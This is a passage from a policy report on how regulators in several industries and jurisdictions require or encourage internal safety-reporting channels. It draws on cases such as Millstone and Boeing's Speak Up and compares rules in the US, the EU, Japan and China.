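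In January 1999 Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's*, gave the commissioners the NRC staff's assessment of the programme and a recommendation on closing the order. According to the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999), sixteen days later its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, named an administrative law judge from the commission's licensing board panel to lead an independent review of some of the 1996 dismissals at Millstone by the parent company, Northeast Utilities. The commission's inspector general had questioned how the NRC handled concerns about why two or more of the employees had lost their jobs. In March four commissioners approved the closure paper and Jackson disapproved it in part, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999).

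### Boeing and Speak Up

In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, Congress required an expert review of the company's safety management. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened the experts in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, their report, came out in February 2024. A panel covering an unused door had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight the month before, but investigating that accident was not part of the experts' job.

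Boeing's employees mostly took their concerns to their managers, whereas Millstone's workers had gone to the regulator. Boeing had run a channel called Speak Up since 2019 and described it as a preferred way to report, but employees doubted its anonymity and did not understand which of several reporting systems to use, or when. Telling a manager may work well if the manager is good, but the experts could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way. People who did file a report were not consistently told the outcome. Boeing's motto for staff behaviour was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the experts observed that the company focused on speaking and paid little or no attention to seeking and listening.

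Some investigators also had conflicts of interest. Managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including those from their own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to report for this reason.

The experts looked especially closely at the 1,000 or so Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect their independence, which the experts considered an improvement. Even so, some of these employees described changes in how their bosses behaved towards them, or new assignments they hadn't asked for. The experts thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. They asked for figures on whether Boeing's reforms for this group were working, but the company did not provide any.

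Besides fear of punishment, the expectation of being ignored can keep employees from using an internal channel. Fortune (2024) reported that two Boeing employees who had argued with their supervisors for six months over safety practices avoided the company's Speak Up system for this reason. Boeing called their allegations unsubstantiated and said that it encourages employees to speak up.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and agreed to track each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes several changes to Speak Up. People who file a report can now follow its status on a private page, and the company no longer assigns the report to their direct manager. These changes answer specific complaints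 in the review. But the new rule might still let the direct manager's boss investigate, and the experts had objected to anyone in the employee's chain of command handling the report.

Boeing also cites the growing number of reports as a sign of growing trust. Reports rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, and Boeing now puts the 2025 figure at nearly four times that of 2023. *The Daily Boeing* (2024), a news roundup by AirInsight, asked early on whether the rise showed a changed culture or just a surge of concerns after the door plug accident.

 

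There is evidence for both readings. A rising count is compatible with distrust, because the experts found that employees distrusted the channel even after Speak Up reports had doubled in the period covered by Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023). The accident clearly mattered too, since reports in the first two months of 2024 ran at more than six times the level of a year earlier, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). But a rush of reports after an accident should fade, and the yearly total kept rising in 2025, though more slowly. Some of the growth may also come from employees filing concerns they used to mention to a manager, which would improve Boeing's records without making anyone more willing to speak up.

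A survey of the employees who work on the FAA's behalf is better evidence, because they report their own experience directly. An outside company ran it, with FAA oversight. Boeing reports that the share who felt someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. About two-thirds of the roughly 900 recipients answered in 2024, so 8.9% is still more than 50 people. These employees also have their own ombudsperson, who reports to a committee of the board twice a year. The survey may not be good evidence of what mechanics on the factory floor experience.

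After investigating the door plug accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended in 2025 that the FAA convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture (*In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*). In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new airplanes but said it would keep assessing the company's safety culture.

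In November 2026 Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference that employees will keep reporting if they feel heard, respected and protected, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). The day before, Boeing's commercial division had announced that it would cut 5% of its workforce. Job cuts are a hard test of that protection, because a manager can more easily get rid of an employee who has reported a problem when the company is already asking whom to lay off.

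### Telling a working channel from a paper one

Regulators, investors and boards can ask a firm for numbers, although each of them can mislead:

- The anonymous share is the proportion of reporters who withhold their names. If it falls, people may have come to trust the firm, or the most frightened may have stopped calling.
- Time to close shows whether reports get stuck. A firm can improve the average by closing cases without investigating them, so it helps to ask about the oldest open cases and how many the firm had to reopen.
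- The share substantiated is the proportion of reports that investigators found to be true. A very low share may mean that investigators dismiss good reports, and a very high one that only people with proof dare to call. The base matters as well. Boeing gives a figure of 42% for its ethics office, which would be about 1,400 cases if the base is the requests with enough information to investigate, and about 1,900 if it is all of them.
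- Staff surveys can ask whether people saw a problem, whether they reported it and whether they would do so again. An outside organisation should run them, and a low response rate is a warning, since frightened people may not answer.
- The later careers of reporters are the most direct evidence on retaliation. If 12 of 40 people who gave their names have left within two years, against 10% of similar colleagues, the firm has some explaining to do. Small firms will have too few cases for this, and it leaves out anonymous reporters.
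- Reports that go straight to the regulator can show that workers have given up on the firm, as the NRC concluded at Millstone. The regulator can count these without relying on the firm at all.

The total number of reports is easy to get but hard to interpret, because it equals the number of problems people notice multiplied by the share they report. If workers at a well-run plant notice 5 serious problems in a year and report 80% of them, while workers at a dangerous plant notice 40 and report 10%, both hotlines receive four reports. A regulator who sees only the totals can't tell the plants apart, and one who rewards low totals gives managers at both a reason to discourage calls. A survey can tell the plants apart by estimating the share of problems that workers report.

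An outsider can also pick a few closed cases and trace each one from report to outcome, much as the overseers at Millstone had to do. For the false certificate, the outsider would find out when the call came in, who investigated it, whether anyone tested the vessel before the restart, and where the engineer works now.

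## What do the rules for nuclear, aviation, offshore, rail and chemical firms require?

Most industry safety rules require much less than a working channel needs. Apart from laws that cover many industries, such as the EU's whistleblower directive, only aviation rules already place a general duty on firms in the US and Europe to run an internal channel. US nuclear firms face a strict ban on retaliation, but regulators expect them to provide a channel without requiring it. Offshore rules mostly direct workers to the regulator, and US rail law mainly covers retaliation. In chemicals, a US requirement to have a channel is due to apply from May 2027, but the government has proposed withdrawing it.

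### Nuclear power

The Energy Reorganization Act forbids US nuclear employers, including plant operators and contractors, to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. It protects workers who report a violation to their employer or the government, refuse to take part in one, or testify about one.

Until 1992, the Act did not clearly protect internal reports. At a nuclear plant under construction in Texas, the contractor Brown & Root fired a quality inspector who had been reporting defects through the company's own system. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not protect the inspector because he had never contacted a government body. The ruling gave workers who wanted protection a reason to call the NRC instead of reporting internally. Other courts disagreed with it, and in 1992 Congress amended the Act to cover reports to an employer.

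Two agencies enforce the ban. The Department of Labor can order an employer to reinstate a worker with back pay. The NRC can't do that, but its own regulations have long included a similar ban, and it can fine a company that violates them or act against the company's licence. Those regulations have also required plants to display notices about how to contact the NRC, and have barred agreements that would stop a worker from doing so.

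The internal channel has a weaker legal basis, because it rests on a policy statement, and a company that ignores a policy statement has not broken a rule. The NRC issued the statement as complaints about Millstone mounted. It expected companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where people feel free to raise concerns and the company reviews them promptly, deals with them in order of importance and reports back. The alternative process in the NRC's 2005 guidance is one way to achieve this.

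The NRC can penalise a plant that fires an engineer for calling the agency. If a plant has no hotline and a workforce too frightened to complain, but nobody has suffered retaliation, there may be no violation to cite. The NRC can still write to the company, ask for a plan and look more closely at the plant, and the company will probably take this seriously because it depends on the NRC for its licence. If it doesn't, the NRC can issue a binding order, as it eventually did at Millstone.

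Leaving the reporting channel as an expectation rather than a rule has some merit, because a rule would have to specify things that an inspector can check, and a channel that exists only on paper might satisfy it.

### Aviation

The FAA requires US airlines to have a safety management system that includes a confidential way for employees to report safety concerns. Congress ordered the agency to write this rule after a Colgan Air commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people. The FAA later extended the rule to charter and air tour operators and, after the two 737 MAX crashes, to certain aircraft manufacturers.

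Employees can use the channel to report hazards, incidents and general concerns, or to suggest improvements. They don't have to allege that anyone broke a law, so an engineer can report doubts about a procedure that is legal but badly designed. The employer must monitor these reports as part of its routine for finding and fixing hazards. It must also have a policy on what behaviour can lead to discipline.

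The FAA leaves much of the reporting system's design to each company. Confidential reports need not be anonymous, and the rule does not specify whether the reporter's own manager may investigate, which was one of the problems at Boeing. A separate law, AIR21, forbids retaliation against airline workers who report safety violations. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers' workers after the 737 MAX crashes.

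The EU adopted Regulation 376/2014 because lawmakers expected air traffic to grow and didn't want the number of accidents to grow with it, not in response to any single accident. The regulation specifies what happens after a report in more detail than the American rule does. If an employer finds a safety risk in a report, it must normally send the aviation authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and its final results within three months.

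### Just culture

The European regulation bases its protection for people who report on an idea called "just culture". Front-line staff, such as pilots and mechanics, should not be punished for actions that are reasonable given their training and experience, but they can still be punished for gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts.

Suppose a mechanic leaves a torch in an aircraft's wheel bay after a long shift, realises at home and phones to report it. The employer can retrieve the torch and review its checks for missing tools, but it can't use the report to discipline the mechanic. A mechanic who signed for an inspection that never took place would not have this protection.

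The difficult cases lie in between. For example, everyone on a night shift might skip the second of two checks on a panel because the supervisor wants the aircraft out by six, and one morning the panel comes loose. Under the regulation, gross negligence requires a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility that seriously affects safety or causes foreseeable damage. A mechanic who followed the shift's usual practice may well not have been grossly negligent. But the mechanic broke a written rule on purpose, and an employer could call that wilful misconduct. If the employer does, the rest of the shift will probably stop reporting skipped checks.

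To make such decisions more predictable, employers must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how they will apply just culture. Each member state must also name a body that workers can complain to if an employer breaks the promise. Prosecutors can still bring charges under national criminal law, so a mechanic who reports a serious mistake runs some risk of prosecution.

### Offshore oil and gas

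In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The US and the EU both rewrote their offshore safety rules afterwards.

The EU's offshore safety directive places the main reporting duty on governments. Each member state must make sure that its offshore regulator can receive confidential reports of safety and environmental concerns from anyone, and can investigate them without revealing who made them. Companies have to tell their employees and contractors about this external channel and include it in training and notices.

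This makes some sense on a rig. The worker's employer, the rig's owner and the company paying for the well may be three different companies, so the employer's internal channel might not reach anyone who can stop the drilling. The worker may also be living on the rig for weeks with the person the report is about.

The US rules instead require stop-work authority, which lets anyone working on an offshore facility, including contractors' staff, halt a job without getting permission if they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Whoever is in charge of the job must then make sure it stops safely. A designated person with final authority on the facility decides when the danger has passed, and the company must record the decision to resume.

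Stop-work authority is faster than a hotline, but it suits dangers that people can see developing, such as a crane lifting a load over someone. It is less suited to a false test certificate, because a worwho suspects one could stop the job, but it might take days of checking records to find out whether the test took place. The person who decides when to resume work might also be under pressure to keep to the schedule.

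US operators must also have procedures for reporting unsafe conditions and post a notice explaining how to make a report, but these reports go to the federal offshore regulator. The rules let workers stop a job "without fear of reprisal", but it is less clear how workers can enforce that protection. The House of Representatives passed a bill to protect offshore whistleblowers in 2010, but it never became law. A contractor's employee who stops a job and is not called back after the shift ends may find it hard to obtain a remedy.

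### Rail

The US Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad employees who report violations of federal railroad safety law or gross misuse of federal railroad funds, according to LawAI. LawAI says the Act also directs a government agency to set up a process for reporting security problems and other weaknesses. The government runs that process, so it does not give workers a way to report problems inside the railroad.

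Hidden injuries have been a particular concern in the rail industry. Railroads must report many injuries to the government, and a supervisor with a good safety record may not want an injury added to it. The Act therefore protects workers who report that they were hurt on the job. Congress later forbade railroads to delay or interfere with an injured worker's medical treatment, after complaints that managers were doing so to keep injuries out of the official counts.

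Federal accident-reporting rules also require railroads to have a policy against harassment intended to stop people reporting accidents and injuries, and a procedure for handling complaints about it. This internal channel is mandatory, but it covers only such harassment and would not help a track inspector who thinks a bridge is unsafe. The inspector could tell a supervisor or contact the Federal Railroad Administration, and might also have access to a confidential near-miss programme, which railroads join voluntarily.

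The Act also protects some workers who refuse to work in hazardous conditions, but only if the danger is imminent and serious and they have no reasonable alternative. This resembles stop-work authority, but the worker may have to prove afterwards that the conditions were bad enough.

### Chemicals: a channel duty on paper

Two US agencies regulate major chemical hazards. OSHA issued a process safety standard in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program, which also protects people living nearby. The programme covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and farm suppliers, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*.

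At first, the EPA copied OSHA's rules on involving staff word for word, except that it changed "employer" to "owner or operator", according to its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Plants had to consult employees about hazards and show them the safety analyses, but they didn't have to open a reporting channel.

In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety. The EPA tightened its chemical safety rules in January 2017, the first Trump administration undid many of the changes in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and expanded many of them in 2024. Many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Sidley. Each new version of the rules has led to lawsuits, most of which are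 still pending but dormant.

The channel duty came with EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024). The current text, as published in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires companies to set up a process through which employees and their representatives can report to the company, the EPA or both. They can report:

- a hazard that nobody has addressed and that could lead to a catastrophic release
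- an accident that the company should have reported to the EPA but didn't
- any other breach of the programme's rules.

People can report by name or anonymously, and the company must keep a record of each report for three years. The duty applies to all processes in the programme except the lowest-risk group.

If the invented chemical plant fell under the programme's strictest tier, the engineer could use this channel to report the false certificate. That tier's regulations require a company to document each test on a pressure vessel, including who performed it, when, and with what result, so a certificate for a test that nobody ran breaches them. It is less clear whether a contractor's employee could use the channel, because the provision refers only to "employees and their representatives", whereas the rules on investigating accidents explicitly mention contract employees.

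The provision provides for an internal channel but does not require the company to investigate a report, tell the reporter what came of it or inform the board. By contrast, the 2024 rule requires companies to send their boards the findings of certain outside safety audits. The three-year record could still be valuable, because after an accident an inspector can use it to check whether anyone had warned of the danger.

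For processes in the strictest tier, the rule also includes a form of stop-work authority. Employees who know the process can recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge if they see the potential for a catastrophic release, and a qualified operator in charge can shut down all or part of the process. This is narrower than the offshore rule, under which anyone can stop a dangerous job.

### The proposal to withdraw it

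Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with the new staff provisions, and the EPA may remove most of them before then. In February 2026 it proposed to drop the reporting process, the three-year record and the shutdown provision. The proposal would also end the requirements to train people on the staff participation plan and to consult employees about how to act on safety findings. Plants would still have to keep a written participation plan, tell employees about it every year and share hazard information with them.

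Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's note from August, reports that the comment period had closed and a final rule was expected later in the year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, still described them as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* on 24 September 2026. The 2024 provisions were therefore still law then, although companies did not yet have to comply with them. The proposal would keep the May 2027 date for staff participation. If the EPA has not finalized the rule by then and does not postpone the date, companies will have to open channels that the agency wants to abolish.

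The EPA mainly argues that the reporting process duplicates existing channels and protections. Workers can already report violations through the agency's website or by phone, and OSHA enforces a ban on retaliation against people who report breaches of the Clean Air Act. The EPA also regards staff participation as mainly OSHA's responsibility, and it wants the two agencies' rules to match so that a plant can run a single safety programme.

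This argument is more convincing for external reports than for internal ones. The EPA's website does not connect the engineer with anyone inside the plant who can delay Monday's restart. For internal reports, the agency relies on companies to keep improving their safety cultures, and some of the companies that most need an internal channel may be the least likely to do that. The EPA did ask for comments on a compromise that would require companies to run a process for internal reports, while reports to the government would still go through the existing routes.

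The agency also objects that there is little evidence that the provisions prevent accidents. It introduced the reporting process partly because an analysis suggested that companies had reported 6.7% of accidents late. Late reporting is a reason to want better accident records, but it is weak evidence that staff reports would prevent explosions. However, companies have not yet had to comply, so nobody could have measured the results. The EPA has a similar complaint about the evidence for outside audits, but one of its two options for audits is to keep a narrower requirement for ten years and collect data. It did not suggest such a trial for the reporting process.

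The EPA points out that older rules already require emergency shutdown procedures and a qualified operator responsible for carrying them out. In 2024 the agency said it intended only to make sure employees knew about existing powers, not to create new ones. It now worries that companies will read the provision as requiring more than that.

The changes to staff participation would save companies an estimated $11 million a year, less than 5% of the savings from the whole proposal. Spread across all 11,500 facilities, that is just under $1,000 each. The average for the facilities that have to comply would be higher, because the lowest-risk group is exempt.

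Unions and environmental groups want to keep the 2024 provisions. BlueGreen Alliance (2026), a coalition of both, told the EPA that chemical accidents can happen in seconds, so workers need to be able to act without waiting for permission. It noted that the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, recommended stop-work authority after a 2012 explosion at a Chevron refinery and a fatal one at a Tesoro refinery. The alliance also thinks the EPA pays too much attention to how often accidents happen and too little to how bad they could be. It adds that workers can also lose their jobs after an accident, as happened when a Philadelphia refinery closed in 2019.

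The Union of Concerned Scientists sides with the unions in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* and criticises the constant reversals. It says nearly 28,000 public comments informed the 2024 rule. The reversals are a particular problem for a reporting channel, because workers need time to learn that it exists and to see whether it protects people.

Earthjustice cites more than 2,800 incidents since 2004 at facilities in the programme, with 113 deaths. The figures don't show how many of these incidents a reporting channel would have prevented, which depends on how often someone at the plant knew about the danger beforehand and either kept quiet or raised it without result.

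The EPA also thinks that existing protections, together with companies' own efforts, let employees raise concerns "without fear of repercussions", while BlueGreen Alliance thinks that workers need anonymity to do so. The existing protections mostly help people after an employer has punished them, whereas an anonymous report may prevent the punishment.

### The five industries compared

The table shows what firms must provide in each industry, apart from any duties under laws that cover many industries at once.

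| Industry | What prompted the rules | What the firm must provide | Who may use it | Binding or expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (US) | Retaliation complaints, including at Millstone | An alternative process for raising concerns | Employees and contractors | Expected only, though the ban on retaliation is binding |
| Aviation (US) | The Colgan Air crash, then the 737 MAX crashes | A confidential reporting system | Employees | Binding |
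| Aviation (EU) | Expected growth in air traffic | Mandatory and voluntary reporting systems, follow-up and just culture rules | Pilots, mechanics, air traffic staff and others | Binding |
| Offshore (EU) | Deepwater Horizon | Information and training about the regulator's confidential channel | Anyone | Binding, but the channel is external |
| Offshore (US) | Deepwater Horizon | Stop-work authority, and notices about reporting to the regulator | Everyone working on the facility | Binding, but the reporting channel is external |
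| Rail (US) | Concern about hidden injuries | A procedure for complaints about harassment over accident and injury reports | Anyone | Binding, but narrow |
| Chemicals (US) | The explosion in West, Texas, and later policy reversals | A process for named or anonymous reports to the firm, the EPA or both | Employees and their representatives | Binding from 10 May 2027, unless the EPA withdraws or delays it |

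## How did the EU, Japan and China extend the duty across industries?

Rules written for one industry at a time leave gaps, often in industries that have not yet had a serious failure. The EU and Japan have filled some of these gaps by requiring employers above a certain size in nearly every industry to have internal channels for reporting wrongdoing. China has told firms to pay workers who report hazards internally.

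| | EU | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A directive, which member states turn into national law | A statute | Government policy |
| Which firms | Those with 50 or more workers, and smaller ones in some fields | Those with more than 300 workers | All, starting with high-risk industries |
| What workers can report | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Acts punishable under about 500 laws | Hazards, whether or not they break a law |
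| Main encouragement to report | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation | Rewards |

### The EU: deadlines and a presumption of retaliation

The European Union's whistleblower directive requires firms with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, but firms covered by certain EU laws on finance, aviation incidents, shipping, and offshore oil and gas need one whatever their size. A 20-person company that maintains airliners therefore needs a channel, while one that maintains pressure vessels usually doesn't. Member states can extend the duty to other small firms after assessing the risks of their work, particularly to the environment and public health. Firms with 50 to 249 workers can share the staff who receive and investigate reports.

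Suppose the invented chemical plant is in the EU and the engineer reports the false certificate on 1 March. The firm has seven days, until 8 March, to acknowledge the report. It then has three months, until 8 June at the latest, to tell the engineer what it has done or plans to do, and why. If it doesn't acknowledge the report, the three months start on 8 March, so it gains no time by ignoring the engineer. These deadlines apply only to replies, so the firm could meet the second one by saying on 8 June that it plans to test the vessel in the autumn.

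The engineer can go straight to the authority. It has the same seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six if it can justify the delay. This gives the firm a reason to run a decent channel, since workers who distrust it can report elsewhere.

If the plant demotes the engineer in July, the engineer has to show in court only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the demotion was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. The engineer does not have to prove the employer's motive, though an employer with extensive records of the engineer's missed deadlines may still persuade the court.

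The directive protects contractors' staff, volunteers, job applicants and relatives who suffer because of a report, but a firm has to open its reporting channel only to its own workers. A contractor's welder who sees the false certificate may therefore have to report it to the contractor, which might not want to upset its client, or to the authority. Member states decide whether firms must accept anonymous reports, but the directive protects anonymous reporters if someone later identifies them.

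Negotiators left the protection of workers out of the directive's scope and promised to reconsider later, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2019) on the final compromise. The directive covers nuclear safety, transport safety and the environment, so a report about a leak into a river may well qualify, but a report about a missing guardrail that endangers only the people working beside it may not, unless national law goes further.

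### Late laws and little data

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass the necessary laws, and two more years to apply the duty to set up reporting channels to firms with fewer than 250 workers. Many missed the deadline, by an average of two and a half years according to WeMoral's *EU Whistleblowing Directive*, a vendor's guide. Poland's law took effect in September 2024.

The EU's Court of Justice had by then ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it penalised five more states, with the largest penalty, €34 million, going to Germany. The court imposed these penalties on governments for passing laws late. Each member state sets its own penalties for employers who retaliate, obstruct reports or reveal a reporter's identity, and the directive requires only that those penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

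In July 2024 the European Commission reported that every member state had adopted the directive's main provisions, but that many of the national laws had weaknesses, including in their protection against retaliation. The directive required a fuller evaluation by December 2025, which was also to consider extending the rules to workers' health and safety. The evaluators were unlikely to have much data on internal channels, because member states must send the Commission yearly figures on external reports, if they have them centrally, but not on reports made inside firms.

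### Japan: from a voluntary channel to a compulsory one

Japan passed its Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004, after several scandals in which companies had mislabelled food or concealed defects to avoid recalls. The Act banned retaliation but let companies decide whether to have an internal reporting channel. A government review committee, 公益通報者保護制度検討会 (2024), found that scandals continued at companies whose channels didn't work. It also described a listed company where the department that received reports leaked information about a whistleblower, who suffered as a result.

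In 2020 Japan's parliament made internal reporting channels compulsory for employers with more than 300 workers, starting in June 2022. These employers have to name a handler to receive reports, investigate them and get problems corrected. A handler who reveals a reporter's identity without good reason faces a fine of up to ¥300,000 (roughly $2,000). Smaller employers only have to make an effort to comply.

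In Japan, workers can report acts that carry a criminal penalty or a civil fine under about 500 laws, according to a government overview, 内閣府's *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026). These could well include falsifying a safety record, but probably not using the corroded vessel that passed its minimum test.

Going to the authorities is slightly harder in Japan than in the EU, because the worker needs reasonable grounds for believing the report or must submit a signed written account with reasons. But going to the press can be quicker in Japan. The *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004, official English text from Japanese Law Translation) lets a worker with reasonable grounds go to someone outside, such as a newspaper, if the firm has not said it will investigate 20 days after a written internal report. A worker may also go outside at once if there is an imminent danger to life.

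### What Japanese firms and workers did

In a survey for the 2023 financial year, 91.5% of responding firms with more than 300 staff had an internal whistleblowing system, up from 82.0% in 2016. The rise was fairly small because most of these firms already had a system before the law required one. Among smaller firms, which still have only a non-binding duty to make an effort, the share rose from 26.3% to 46.9%. Publicity and that duty may explain much of this increase, or the sample may have changed. Answering was voluntary, and the committee warns that firms with good systems may be more willing to answer.

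Of the firms with an internal whistleblowing system, 30.0% had received no reports in a year. Firms still seemed to value internal reports, since 76.8% of those with a system named them as a way they discover wrongdoing, a larger share than named internal audits.

An impact assessment by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, *規制の事前評価書* (2025), reports that 261 of 2,373 unlisted firms above the threshold knew the law required them to name a handler but hadn't done so. About half of these firms told the government that supervisors already shared the information and that this caused no particular trouble. That arrangement would be a problem for the engineer, because the supervisor signed the certificate.

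The workers' answers are more worrying, as only 45.6% of 5,000 people at firms with more than 300 staff knew that their employer had a channel. Among 1,089 people who said they would definitely not report a serious breach, about half said one reason was that they didn't know whom to tell. This is easier to fix than fear of retaliation, because employers can at least put a phone number on a poster.

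Better information might lead more workers to report, but it is hard to say how many. Of the workers who knew the system well, 53.7% said they would report a serious breach and 18.3% had reported something in the past, compared with 9.2% and 1.8% of those who didn't know the system. Some of this difference may arise because people learn how a channel works by using it. Firms that train their staff well may also treat staff who report better, which could explain part of the difference too.

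### Japan's 2025 amendment

The survey results helped persuade the government to amend the Act again. The amendment passed in June 2025 and took effect on 1 December 2026. It moves the duty to tell workers about the channel from guidelines into the Act itself, and extends protection to freelancers.

The main change makes some forms of retaliation a crime. A person who dismisses or disciplines a worker for making a protected report can be imprisoned for up to six months or fined up to ¥300,000, and the company can be fined up to ¥30 million. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, a civil court must presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise.

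Japan's presumption and criminal penalties cover only dismissal and formal discipline. A manager who moves the engineer to night shifts because of a report breaks the Act but does not commit this crime, and the engineer has to prove the motive. Members of the review committee disagreed about whether to include transfers. The EU's presumption would help the engineer more, because it covers any kind of harm and has no one-year limit. But the risk of even a short prison sentence in Japan may do more than the EU's presumption to deter an executive from firing someone.

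The amendment also voids agreements not to report and forbids employers to try to identify a whistleblower without good reason, but neither rule has a criminal penalty of its own. The committee worried that a penalty for trying to identify whistleblowers would make investigators afraid to ask legitimate questions.

Searching for whistleblowers became a national issue after Hyogo prefecture tracked down and disciplined an official who had written a document accusing its governor. According to *改正公益通報者保護法12月施行 内部告発者、懲戒なら刑事罰 特定禁止、外部通報も保護* (前川, 2026), similar conduct could now break the rules or lead to punishment, though the government says Hyogo was not the reason it amended the Act. Public officials still have less protection than company employees, because the one-year presumption doesn't apply to them and the fine for organisations doesn't apply to governments.

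Enforcement of the channel duty is uneven too. The Consumer Affairs Agency can now inspect a firm that has named no handler and order it to name one, and a firm that ignores the order can be fined up to ¥300,000. If the firm has a handler but the rest of its system is poor, the agency can only recommend improvements and publicise a refusal. The agency asked for two extra staff to investigate deficient systems and act on them, a small number given that the duty covers every large employer in Japan.

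The committee also considered lowering the threshold to firms with more than 100 workers. Critics objected that small firms receive too few reports to become good at handling them, and that some larger firms weren't yet complying. The committee recommended more publicity and further study.

### China: paying workers to report hazards

In 2024 the State Council's Work Safety Commission, which coordinates safety policy across the Chinese government, issued an opinion on internal hazard reporting. According to 刘 (2024) in the newspaper Legal Daily, the opinion called for reward schemes in mines, oil and gas, chemicals, transport, construction, power and other high-risk industries by the end of June 2025, and in all other industries by the end of that year.

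The opinion is a policy document based on the Work Safety Law, which already requires workers to report hazards and forbids employers from cutting workers' pay or ending their contracts for reporting safety problems. Because the opinion is not a statute, a firm without a reward scheme has not necessarily broken a law. But it may have trouble with local officials, whose superiors assess them partly on how many firms have set up a scheme.

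The opinion encourages workers to report unsafe behaviour, unsafe equipment, unsafe surroundings and weaknesses in safety management, and to suggest improvements. The problems they report don't have to be illegal, so the engineer could report even the corroded vessel.

A plan for construction and gas firms in Shanghai, 上海市住房和城乡建设管理委员会's *推动建立完善全市住房城乡建设领域生产经营单位事故隐患内部报告奖励机制实施方案* (2025), shows how such a scheme should work:

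1. A worker, who may be a temp or an agency worker, reports a hazard by phone, WeChat, email or the firm's own system.
2. The firm checks the report immediately and fixes the hazard if it is real. If a major hazard will take time to fix, the firm sets a deadline, takes emergency measures and tells the local authority.
3. The firm pays a reward from the budget it must set aside for safety, with more money for more serious hazards.
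4. The firm records the hazard, the repair and the reward in a ledger, and the worker signs for the money.

Government inspectors check that the scheme exists and is funded. A construction firm without one automatically fails its annual safety rating. After an accident, officials must review how well the firm ran its scheme.

Firms can also benefit from accepting reports. Li Haowen, an official at the Ministry of Emergency Management, told Legal Daily that if inspectors find a hazard that staff have already reported internally, the firm should not be fined for it under the relevant rules. On its own, this could tempt firms to record hazards without fixing them, but Shanghai's plan threatens severe punishment for doing so. Whether a firm is punished there would depend largely on how long an inspector thinks the repair should take.

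### Yunnan's whistleblower rules

Shanghai's plan offers little to workers who are afraid to report. It tells firms to protect reporters' lawful rights and to favour good reporters in promotions, but it provides no way to report anonymously. Yunnan province's October 2023 rules for its state-owned firms, 云南省国资委's *省属企业安全生产“吹哨人”管理办法* (2023), go much further. They call the reporter a *chuishaoren*, or "whistleblower", and cover illegal conduct as well as hazards.

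A worker in Yunnan can report to the parent company of the firm with the problem. To claim a reward anonymously, the worker agrees on a password with the person handling the report and supplies a code that later proves the worker's identity. Staff may not reveal the worker's name, pass the report to the people accused in it, or examine the handwriting of an anonymous letter. If someone leaks a reporter's identity and the employer retaliates, the leaker faces severe punishment.

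The company must investigate, tell the worker the result and punish those responsible for any confirmed problem. The worker can receive 500 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $700) for an ordinary hazard. The province's separate reward rules set the minimum reward for a major hazard or illegal conduct.

### Do rewards bring in the right reports?

Paying workers to report hazards probably works best for hazards that nobody minds hearing about. A worker who notices a loose handrail has little to fear from reporting it but may not bother to fill in a form, and a small payment could be enough to persuade them.

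Chinese officials cite early results to show that the schemes work. In March 2024, before the national opinion came out, Liaoning province told firms to start them. By August, 7,529 firms had done so, and they had fixed 37,305 hazards that staff reported and paid out 1.606 million yuan. This is about five hazards per firm and 43 yuan ($6) per hazard, so most of the hazards were probably minor, or many reports earned nothing. The figures don't show how many hazards the firms would have found anyway.

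The Jinan branch of Sinopec, a state-owned oil company, has run a reporting scheme since 2011. The branch says that people have reported 642 hazards since 2021, and that dealing with 62 of them directly prevented accidents. The second figure depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the company has a reason to overstate it.

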